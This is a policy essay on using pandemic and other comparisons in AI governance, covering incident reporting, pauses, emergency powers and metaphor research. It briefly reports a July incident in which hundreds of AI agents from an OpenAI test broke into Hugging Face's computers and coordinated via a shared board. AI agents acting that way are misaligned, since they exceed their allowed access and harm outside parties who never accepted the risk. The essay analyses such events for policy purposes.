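Counting is therefore worth copying for common harms if companies must report them and disclose how much people use the product. It will never give much warning of a catastrophe, which would stay in phase 1 until the day it happened. For rare and serious incidents, it would be better to copy how public health investigates a single outbreak. METR wants independent researchers to find out which models an incident involved, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether particular training had encouraged the behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*,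 though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Contact tracing suits the Hugging Face attack unusually well. The agents shared files and messages on one board, so investigators could trace which agent had learned a trick from which other agent. This is one of the few incidents in which AI harm may literally have spread from one case to the next.

### Pauses and emergency powers as lockdowns

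Both sides of the argument over pausing AI can cite the pandemic response of 2020. Supporters say that drastic measures work best early, while opponents point to closed schools and officials who kept their emergency powers for too long.

Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, makes the second argument. Before Covid-19 he expected AI to follow the path of railways and bicycles, which frightened people at first and then made them richer. The pandemic changed his mind about institutions more than about technology. He thinks governments chose the most drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing, and rarely admitted mistakes. He concludes that the same institutions that did badly in 2020 could use fear of an AI catastrophe to justify permanent control over computing and research.

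This is a claim about how officials behave, so the differences between a virus and a computer program don't refute it. It also fits parts of the record, such as 1976, when American officials kept a vaccination campaign going because no one had decided what would make them stop. But Bate names no particular decision or country, which makes his account of Covid-19 hard to check. Some emergency measures do end. The US government lifted its controls on two Anthropic models after less than three weeks, although it kept the right to bring them back.

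Bate is less convincing when he says that liability, competition and reputation restrain private companies better than anything restrains the state. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong, and it had no chance to refuse the risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing law may cover such cases but will produce confusing rulings, and that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a human intended. If Bate wants liability to replace regulation, Congress would probably have to strengthen liability law first.

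Krakovna and Bate seem to draw opposite lessons from the pandemic, since she thought governments did too little and he thinks they did too much. Both can be right, because a government that acts late often has only blunt measures left, as Britain did in March 2020. A narrow power that a legislature has debated in advance addresses both concerns.

Calling a pause in training frontier models a "lockdown" is also misleading about what people would lose. The pause would directly restrict only a handful of companies, and everyone else would lose the benefits of models that don't exist yet. Switching off a model that hospitals and banks already depend on would be closer to a lockdown.

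Unlike an AI pause, a lockdown helps the country that imposes it even if its neighbors do nothing. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst objected that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely in its own economy. Neither had much evidence about Beijing's intentions, and their disagreement matters more to the case for a national pause than the events of the 2020 pandemic do.

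A pause also lacks a natural end, unlike a wave of infections. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group that wants to halt all frontier development, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to AP. That goal could at least give the pause an end date. The group modeled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, not on Covid-19. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to declare AI development a national emergency, which is supposed to be temporary, but he also wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

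Wilkinson and colleagues recommend conditions that trigger the powers automatically, together with judicial limits and public scrutiny. These conditions are hard to write. The FRONTIER Act, another bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but two honest officials could disagree about whether a test result meets that standard. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block action altogether. A law could reduce the problem by naming observable events, such as agents from a test gaining access to an outside company's computers. It should also name the conditions for ending a suspension, because officials who fear blame will find it safer to extend one.

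### An alert system or treaty modeled on the WHO

People who propose a WHO for AI usually imagine an organization that detects a danger, warns the world and coordinates the response. The WHO did give a warning in January 2020, when it declared an international emergency before most countries had many cases. But coordination mostly failed. Sweden relied on voluntary measures, China imposed strict quarantine, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this partly on the WHO, which was already weak and could not enforce anything. They think the new Pandemic Agreement has not fixed this, because its provisions on sharing vaccines and on long-term funding are missing or nonbinding.

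A copy of the WHO could therefore usefully pass on warnings, but it would do little to help governments make anyone act on them. It would also depend on companies for information. Europe has already tried a small version of such a system. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later filed a report on the German wiki.

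But OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident that the Commission knew about, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) similarly argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An alert system that lets each company decide what is serious will miss the ambiguous early cases, where an alert is most valuable.

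Reporting deadlines are easier to write than definitions, and lawmakers have set several. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill, would allow 15 days. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in far less time than that, so the bill would give the government a record of such an incident but would seldom let it intervene while the incident was happening.

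A permanent AI body may be better modeled on the Financial Stability Board. The Board scores large banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank that passes a certain score automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, without anyone declaring an emergency. An AI body could treat developers similarly, for example by requiring more frequent inspections of those whose models run power grids or hospitals. However, bank regulators can enforce these rules because every large bank needs a license, while AI developers don't. Poorer countries also had little say in the financial rules that rich ones wrote after 2008, and they would have reason to expect the same with AI.

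Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams from the government institutes that already test AI models, organized among countries that trust each other, such as G7 members. This is realistic, but it leaves out China, which has some of the most capable developers. The teams would need at least a way to contact their Chinese counterparts, but the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September still wasn't working in mid-November.

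### Documented mistakes and possible ones

All of these mistakes are possible, but clear evidence that the pandemic comparison led an official to make one is hard to find. Wilkinson et al., Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al. document no such case. The best-documented errors came from comparing one disease outbreak with another. An American health secretary took the death toll of 1918 as a forecast for 1976, and British planners expected the next pandemic to behave like influenza. These cases show how a comparison can mislead a government, but not that one has done so in AI policy.

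China officially uses the pandemic comparison in its emergency plan, but it still tries to prevent harm. Its rules already require developers to have public AI services assessed before release. Britain, by contrast, may have been wrong to treat AI as a slow background risk and not enough like a sudden emergency. In Washington, lawmakers who wanted new rules after July mostly cited the break-in itself, and the administration reportedly considered a watchdog modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers rather than on a public health agency.

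Evidence is lacking partly because such influence is hard to see from outside. Khong could show that comparisons had shaped the Vietnam decisions because he had records of private discussions, and hardly any such records are public for AI policy. For now, the danger of being misled is a good reason to check a proposal, but it doesn't explain why AI policy has gone the way it has.

### Authority, exercises and channels

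Some pandemic measures carry over to AI because they address problems officials face in any emergency. Akash Wasil's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* takes its examples from the PREVENT Pandemics Act, the American law that created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office is meant to settle which agency does what, run drills, advise on international cooperation and keep the president informed. Wasil wants similar arrangements for AI. He also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because scientists understand germs better than they understand frontier models, dangerous biological research already has rules, and threats from AI are more varied.

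Deciding who is in charge should come first. After the break-in, the AI Kill Switch Act proposed giving the main power to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department. Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also wanted more money for the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Within Congress, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

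Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost almost nothing. Health officials could lead the response to an engineered virus, and cybersecurity officials the response to an attack by AI agents, provided that both know who makes the decisions in an incident that involves both.

Prearranged channels would have helped in several of these cases. During WannaCry, some British hospitals shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. A confidential channel for companies to compare their logs might have shortened that delay, though it isn't publicly known when OpenAI first realized that its agents were responsible. Gaudette asked the Senate for a clear federal contact for utilities during an attack.

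Governments can test whether these measures work by running exercises. Wasil suggests two scenarios. In one, a whistleblower reveals a technique that makes a widely used model capable of designing a biological weapon, and the government has little time to act before the technique spreads. In the other, an AI system starts to automate AI research, and its successors quickly become too capable for their safeguards. Wilkinson and colleagues add that officials should practice explaining a crisis to the public, because governments that disagreed about the causes of Covid-19 found it much harder to cooperate.

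Britain held pandemic exercises for years before 2020 but did not act enough on the results, so each AI exercise needs an official who is required to fix the problems it uncovers. The scenarios also need to be replaced often. An exercise written in early 2026 would probably have featured a single rogue model, and would not have prepared anyone for 700 agents that worked together through a message board.

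## Word a comparison for the public without misleading

Psychologists can test whether comparisons change people's judgments by giving two groups the same facts with different comparisons and seeing whether their recommendations differ.

### Old wars and a city called Addison

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich did something similar with foreign policy in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked students what the United States should do about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor. Some students read a version with small reminders of World War II, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials gave a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, in which the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk was President Johnson's secretary of state). These details were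 irrelevant to what the United States should do, but students who read the World War II version recommended more forceful action. Because nobody had openly made a comparison, the students had none to dispute, whereas Johnson's advisers could at least argue about Korea.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half of the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures. Among students who read about a beast, 74% proposed more policing or harsher punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students pointed to the figures and only 15 pointed to the metaphor.

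In a second experiment, changing one word from "beast" to "virus" produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap vanished when people saw the word only in a separate vocabulary task before reading, so the metaphor apparently has to describe the problem. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of "beast" readers wanted to look further into the police or prisons, compared with 22% of "virus" readers. The difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence, so an opening comparison seems to affect how people interpret the facts that follow. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found a similar effect when people chose from a list of measures instead of suggesting their own.

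*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four attempts to reproduce this result, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. The experiments added a neutral version of the text that called crime a "problem", and two of them also asked people which measures they preferred before they read it. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four. In the largest, the average preference for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Reading about rising crime had a much clearer effect. In the first American experiment, it raised the average from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word the text used.

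In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion had shifted. People had considered one measure on the list, a neighborhood watch program, closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. When the researchers counted it as reform, in data that combined the largest of the four experiments with a new one of their own, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers preferred enforcement. Reclassifying an answer after seeing the data is a weak way to defend a result, especially since "virus" readers had shown the stronger preference for enforcement under the old classification.

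Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed option. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the "beast" version and 53.4% of those who read the "virus" version. That gap is less than half the 2011 gap. In the same experiment, Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart. A metaphor's effect is therefore probably real but small, and easy to miss in an experiment with a few hundred people. A speaker can't expect one word to win over a hostile audience. But a few percentage points can matter when millions of people hear the word, and most of them won't notice that it influenced them.

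### What changes readers' minds about AI

Critics often complain that journalists write about AI as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this affects what readers believe. American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version might say that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other would refer to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers compared how far each group's opinions moved on 13 measures, such as who is responsible when AI does harm. The evidence favored no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

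Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterward they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

This doesn't show that the nuclear comparison changed anyone's mind, because it was one line among several pages of alarming material. The questions about testing also differed before and after the reading, which could account for part of that change. Still, Hou and colleagues and Steen and colleagues both found that the subject of a text affected readers more than its style. "AI is now where Covid-19 was in February 2020" predicts what will happen next, so it is at least partly a matter of subject, and a writer can't excuse it as a figure of speech.

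The most frightening comparison may be a poor choice for someone who wants the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public. Their result is about which messages work, and a message about a smaller danger can still work well.

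### The comparisons people already make

Most people don't think of pandemics or atomic bombs when asked about AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The largest were tools such as calculators (10%), brains (10%) and search engines (9%), followed by assistants and robots. Some people chose a genie, a child or a god, and 0.5% chose a thief. There was no group for pandemics or weapons, although the question was about how AI works, not how dangerous it is.

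Over those months, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those with computers and search engines became rarer. The researchers estimated that the share of metaphors describing AI as human-like rose by 34%. These data are from before AI agents became common, so the current mix may be different.

In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass* used focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults in December 2025. It found that the public talks about AI in terms of brains, machines, monsters and fakes, while politicians talk about journeys, races and war. The politicians' favorite image, AI as a journey, accounts for only 2.3% of what the public says. These images affect which policies seem sensible. Stone (2026) points out in *Narrative Frames* that calling AI development a "race" draws attention to speed and away from safety.

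A speaker who brings up Covid-19 is therefore usually adding a comparison that listeners would not have made themselves. Listeners remember the pandemic vividly, but they may not know which memories the speaker wants them to apply to AI.

### Matt Shumer's February 2020

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes AI writing tools. In February 2026 he published an online essay that spread so widely that Fortune printed a shortened version. "Think back to February 2020," Shumer (2026) writes in *Something big is happening in AI*. At that time, he says, a few people were talking about a virus overseas, and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. He thought AI had reached the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

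His evidence came mostly from his own work. He could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished app that usually needed no corrections. The AI wrote the code, tested the app by clicking through it and fixed whatever didn't work. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals to have the same experience within one to five years, perhaps sooner. He also cited Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

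The advice that followed was mild. He told readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, experiment with it for an hour a day, save some money, be careful about new debts and encourage their children to be adaptable. None of this depends on the pandemic comparison, and most of it would be reasonable even if AI progressed much more slowly than he expected. He also invited readers to follow him on social media to learn which model was best, so the essay was partly an advertisement for his expertise.

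Shumer used two timetables without saying so. His opening describes a world that changed in three weeks, but his forecast for jobs covers several years. February 2020 is a fair example if he meant only that people outside the industry were slow to notice an important change. He gave no evidence that the rest of 2026 would resemble the spring of 2020.

### The replies

John Coogan, who writes a daily column for the technology show TBPN, replied almost at once in *AI Is Not Covid*. He accepted that the new coding models were remarkable and that people should tell their friends about them, but he hated the comparison. His first reason was that Covid infections had to level off, while the computing power and energy that go into AI could grow for a very long time. He expected AI to affect everyday life in a series of steps, with bottlenecks between them that would give people time to adjust.

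The point about infections is correct but doesn't weaken the essay much, since Shumer asked readers to remember only the early weeks. The point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection because it concerns the timetable.

Coogan's second reason was that AI would affect people very unevenly. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone. But patients still want a human surgeon, and parents won't leave their children with a robot, so news about coding tools is of little use to surgeons and teachers in the short run. He may have overstated the contrast, since Covid was far more dangerous to the old than to the young. He and Shumer also agreed on more than the headline suggests, because Shumer had written that jobs requiring physical presence, trust or a license would take longer to replace.

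Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, objected mainly to the fear Shumer's essay would cause. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier both work with the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. They agreed that AI could do complex work very quickly and that people needed to adapt. But they argued that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, whatever the author intends, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. Shumer had already said he didn't mean to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier also noticed a tension between his claim that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and his description of how anyone could now build an app by asking for one.

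Some warnings ought to frighten people, so fear alone is not a reason to reject one. But their reply is good evidence of the opening's effect, because these two attentive readers apparently remembered the pandemic better than Shumer's advice. They accused him of wanting people to become "preppers rather than creators", although he had spent much of the essay telling readers to build things with AI. Their own recommendations, which included a tax credit for training workers to use AI, had much the same aim as his.

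### What happened in the next ten months

Some of Shumer's claims were specific enough to check by early December 2026.

| Claim in February 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The debate about AI "hitting a wall" is over | Borne out. On METR's tests, the longest tasks that models can handle went from about five hours of human work to about a week |
| Today's models will be obsolete in a year | Borne out early. Both companies whose models he recommended have released much better ones |
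| If AI can half do a task now, it will do it almost perfectly in six months | Too strong. None of the six recent models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees |
| AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of the year | Partly borne out. The evidence is stronger for hacking than for office work |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Too early to judge |

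Shumer was right about the direction of progress and that many people were judging AI by models that were years old. He was less reliable when he generalized from software, where a program can test its own work, to professions where results are harder to check.

No upheaval like that of March 2020 followed in March 2026. On the day Fortune printed the essay, Coogan pointed to new figures showing that American employers had added 130,000 jobs in a month, twice what economists expected. One month's figures are weak evidence about the next five years. But a reader who took the essay's opening literally would have expected a collapse within weeks, and might have decided by summer that the whole essay was wrong, including the parts that turned out to be right.

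### What readers add to a comparison

Everyone who thinks back to February 2020 already knows what happened in March, so the comparison makes a forecast about AI feel as certain as a memory. A writer in 1976 could have written an equally gripping opening about a strange virus at an Army base, a few worried experts and an unsuspecting public, but that virus disappeared. People can recognize the "this seems overblown" phase of a disaster only afterward, because worries that really are overblown go through the same phase. A more honest writer would mention both years or give a probability.

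A comparison can also do harm by implying the wrong timetable. AI is improving far more slowly than Covid-19 spread, but comparing the two suggests that society has only weeks to act. Politicians who believe this will want emergency powers, and will find it hard to justify still having them a year later if there is no emergency. Comparisons with nuclear war can mislead in the same way. Stanford FSI's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

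Covid-19 is also an unusually risky comparison because people disagree about what went wrong. Thomas Friedman remembers a president who told the country not to worry, and Roger Bate remembers officials who overreacted and wouldn't admit it. A woman whose father died in April 2020 and a man whose restaurant closed for good that month may draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. A speaker can reduce the problem by naming one episode. Both of them could accept the statement "Many governments knew about the virus for a month and didn't order enough tests," whatever they think of lockdowns.

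Mild comparisons can mislead as badly as frightening ones, but people rarely demand evidence for them because comforting statements don't sound like forecasts. In early 2020, some people called the coronavirus "no worse than flu", and those who believed them took fewer precautions. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator may expect it to always get facts right, and someone who thinks of it as a friend may tell it things that a company will store. Chilson and Frazier call AI "the technological equivalent of a ballot" because anyone can use it. But each voter gets one ballot, while people with more money can buy more AI. Someone could also use AI, unlike a ballot, to break into a pension system.

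### Friedman, Sanders and the boy who cried wolf

In his September 2026 column, Friedman openly defended raising the alarm. He wrote that he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came than as someone the wolf ate. He promised to stop once the United States and China began working together to defend water systems, power grids and the internet.

On December 2 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He conceded that AI might turn out well without new safeguards but said he would rather be safe than sorry. The Cato Institute replied with Friedman's fable, warning that if politicians call ordinary progress an emergency, people may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack. Cato cited earlier fears that were followed by little harm, including those about the Y2K computer bug and OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which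 some people considered too dangerous to publish. It also argued that caution has drawbacks, since AI already helps people respond to natural disasters and find hazards at worksites.

Cato's version is closer to the original fable, in which the wolf does come and the villagers ignore the boy because he has lied to them before. Friedman counts only the damage to his own reputation, but a false alarm may do more harm to people who stop listening to warnings.

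But Cato's examples are weaker than they look. Programmers spent years repairing software before January 1, 2000, so the lack of serious failures afterward is partly a sign that the warnings worked. GPT-2 is a better example of an exaggerated fear, though acting on that fear did little harm, because OpenAI published the full model after nine months. It is also hard to find evidence that one false alarm makes people ignore the next. The 1976 vaccination campaign was a famous false alarm, and nobody could establish whether it had made the general public less trusting.

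Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for every level of risk. Suppose an expert correctly believes that a certain AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is still about an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years. If she has cried "wolf" every year, she will probably look foolish by then even though she was right, but ten quiet years wouldn't contradict a warning of "2% a year". Friedman gave no probability. He did say when he would stop warning, which American officials did not do in 1976, but his condition depends on what governments do and not on what anyone learns about the danger.

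The downsides of the proposed measure also matter. Better defenses for water systems and power grids would also stop ordinary criminals, so little is lost if Friedman's wolf never comes. A permanent ban on superintelligence, which Sanders also wants, would have much greater downsides if the danger turned out to be small, so he needs stronger evidence for it than a wish to be safe rather than sorry. Cato's critics can fairly ask it for strong evidence too. Its reply quotes the writer Adam Thierer, who compares strict caution with telling ship captains never to leave port. But a captain mostly risks his own ship and crew, whereas AI companies also put outsiders at risk, as the July break-ins showed.

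Friedman argues more convincingly for speaking up before a disaster, though Cato is more convincing on how to do it. The word "emergency" is most useful for something happening now, such as the attack on Britain's benefits system in November. For a danger that may come later, a speaker can say how likely it seems, what it would look like and what should be done in the meantime.

### Name the likeness, the difference and the policy

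A public comparison should contain three things:

1. **The shared feature.** Say which part of AI resembles which part of the earlier case.
2. **The main difference.** Choose the one most likely to mislead someone who takes the comparison literally.
3. **The policy that follows.** It has to make sense given both the likeness and the difference.

If the difference removes the reason for the policy, the speaker should drop the comparison. The speaker should also drop a comparison that implies no policy, unless they only want to explain how something works.

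A small test suggests that speakers can admit a difference without making a comparison less effective. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) reports showing 250 people one of five short definitions of AI as a process that finds patterns in data. Two definitions did best at helping people understand this and at reducing the idea that AI is conscious. One only described the process, while the other also stated a difference, that AI doesn't have awareness "like humans do". With about 50 people per definition, this is only a hint, and nobody seems to have run the same test on comparisons with pandemics or nuclear weapons.

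Diffusion also found evidence that naming a policy helps. It had people rate five political messages moment by moment as they listened. The best-rated messages all named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done. Messages that offered hope without a plan did well at first but lost their appeal once people had thought about them.

Stating the facts before the comparison is fairer, because a metaphor in the first sentence seems to influence how people read the rest. An explanation of how the two things differ should come right after the explanation of how they are alike, because journalists shorten what they quote. In 2023, a careful sentence about priorities became a headline that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war.

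The first sentence to repair is the popular one:

> AI is now where Covid-19 was in February 2020.

The feature the two cases share is that a fast change is under way and most people haven't noticed how fast it is. The main difference is the pace, which gives a legislature time to act before a crisis begins. A better version would be:

> AI is improving faster than most people realize, just as Covid-19 was spreading faster than most people realized in February 2020. But AI's abilities double in months, not days, so Congress has time to pass an ordinary law defining when the government may suspend a dangerous model, and it should do so this year.

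This version no longer implies that disaster is certain or only weeks away. It also gives opponents something specific to dispute, such as whether the government should have that power.

The second sentence is a reassuring one:

> AI is the new electricity, and we will adapt to it as we always have.

Here the shared feature is slow adoption. The main difference is that attackers and AI agents can do harm without waiting for workplaces to adopt AI. The policy therefore has to treat the two problems separately:

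> Most workplaces will probably need years to reorganize around AI, as factories did with electricity, so employers can take their time. But unlike electric motors, AI agents have broken into another company's computers, so governments should already require developers to isolate dangerous tests.

Someone who believes AI will transform offices within a year can now challenge the first sentence without arguing about whether AI "is" electricity.

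Both new versions are several times as long as the originals, which is a drawback in a headline or a short interview. A speaker who has time for only one sentence should leave out the comparison and keep the policy. "Congress should decide now when the government may suspend an AI model" takes about five seconds to say, and listeners don't have to guess which part of 2020 the speaker has in mind.
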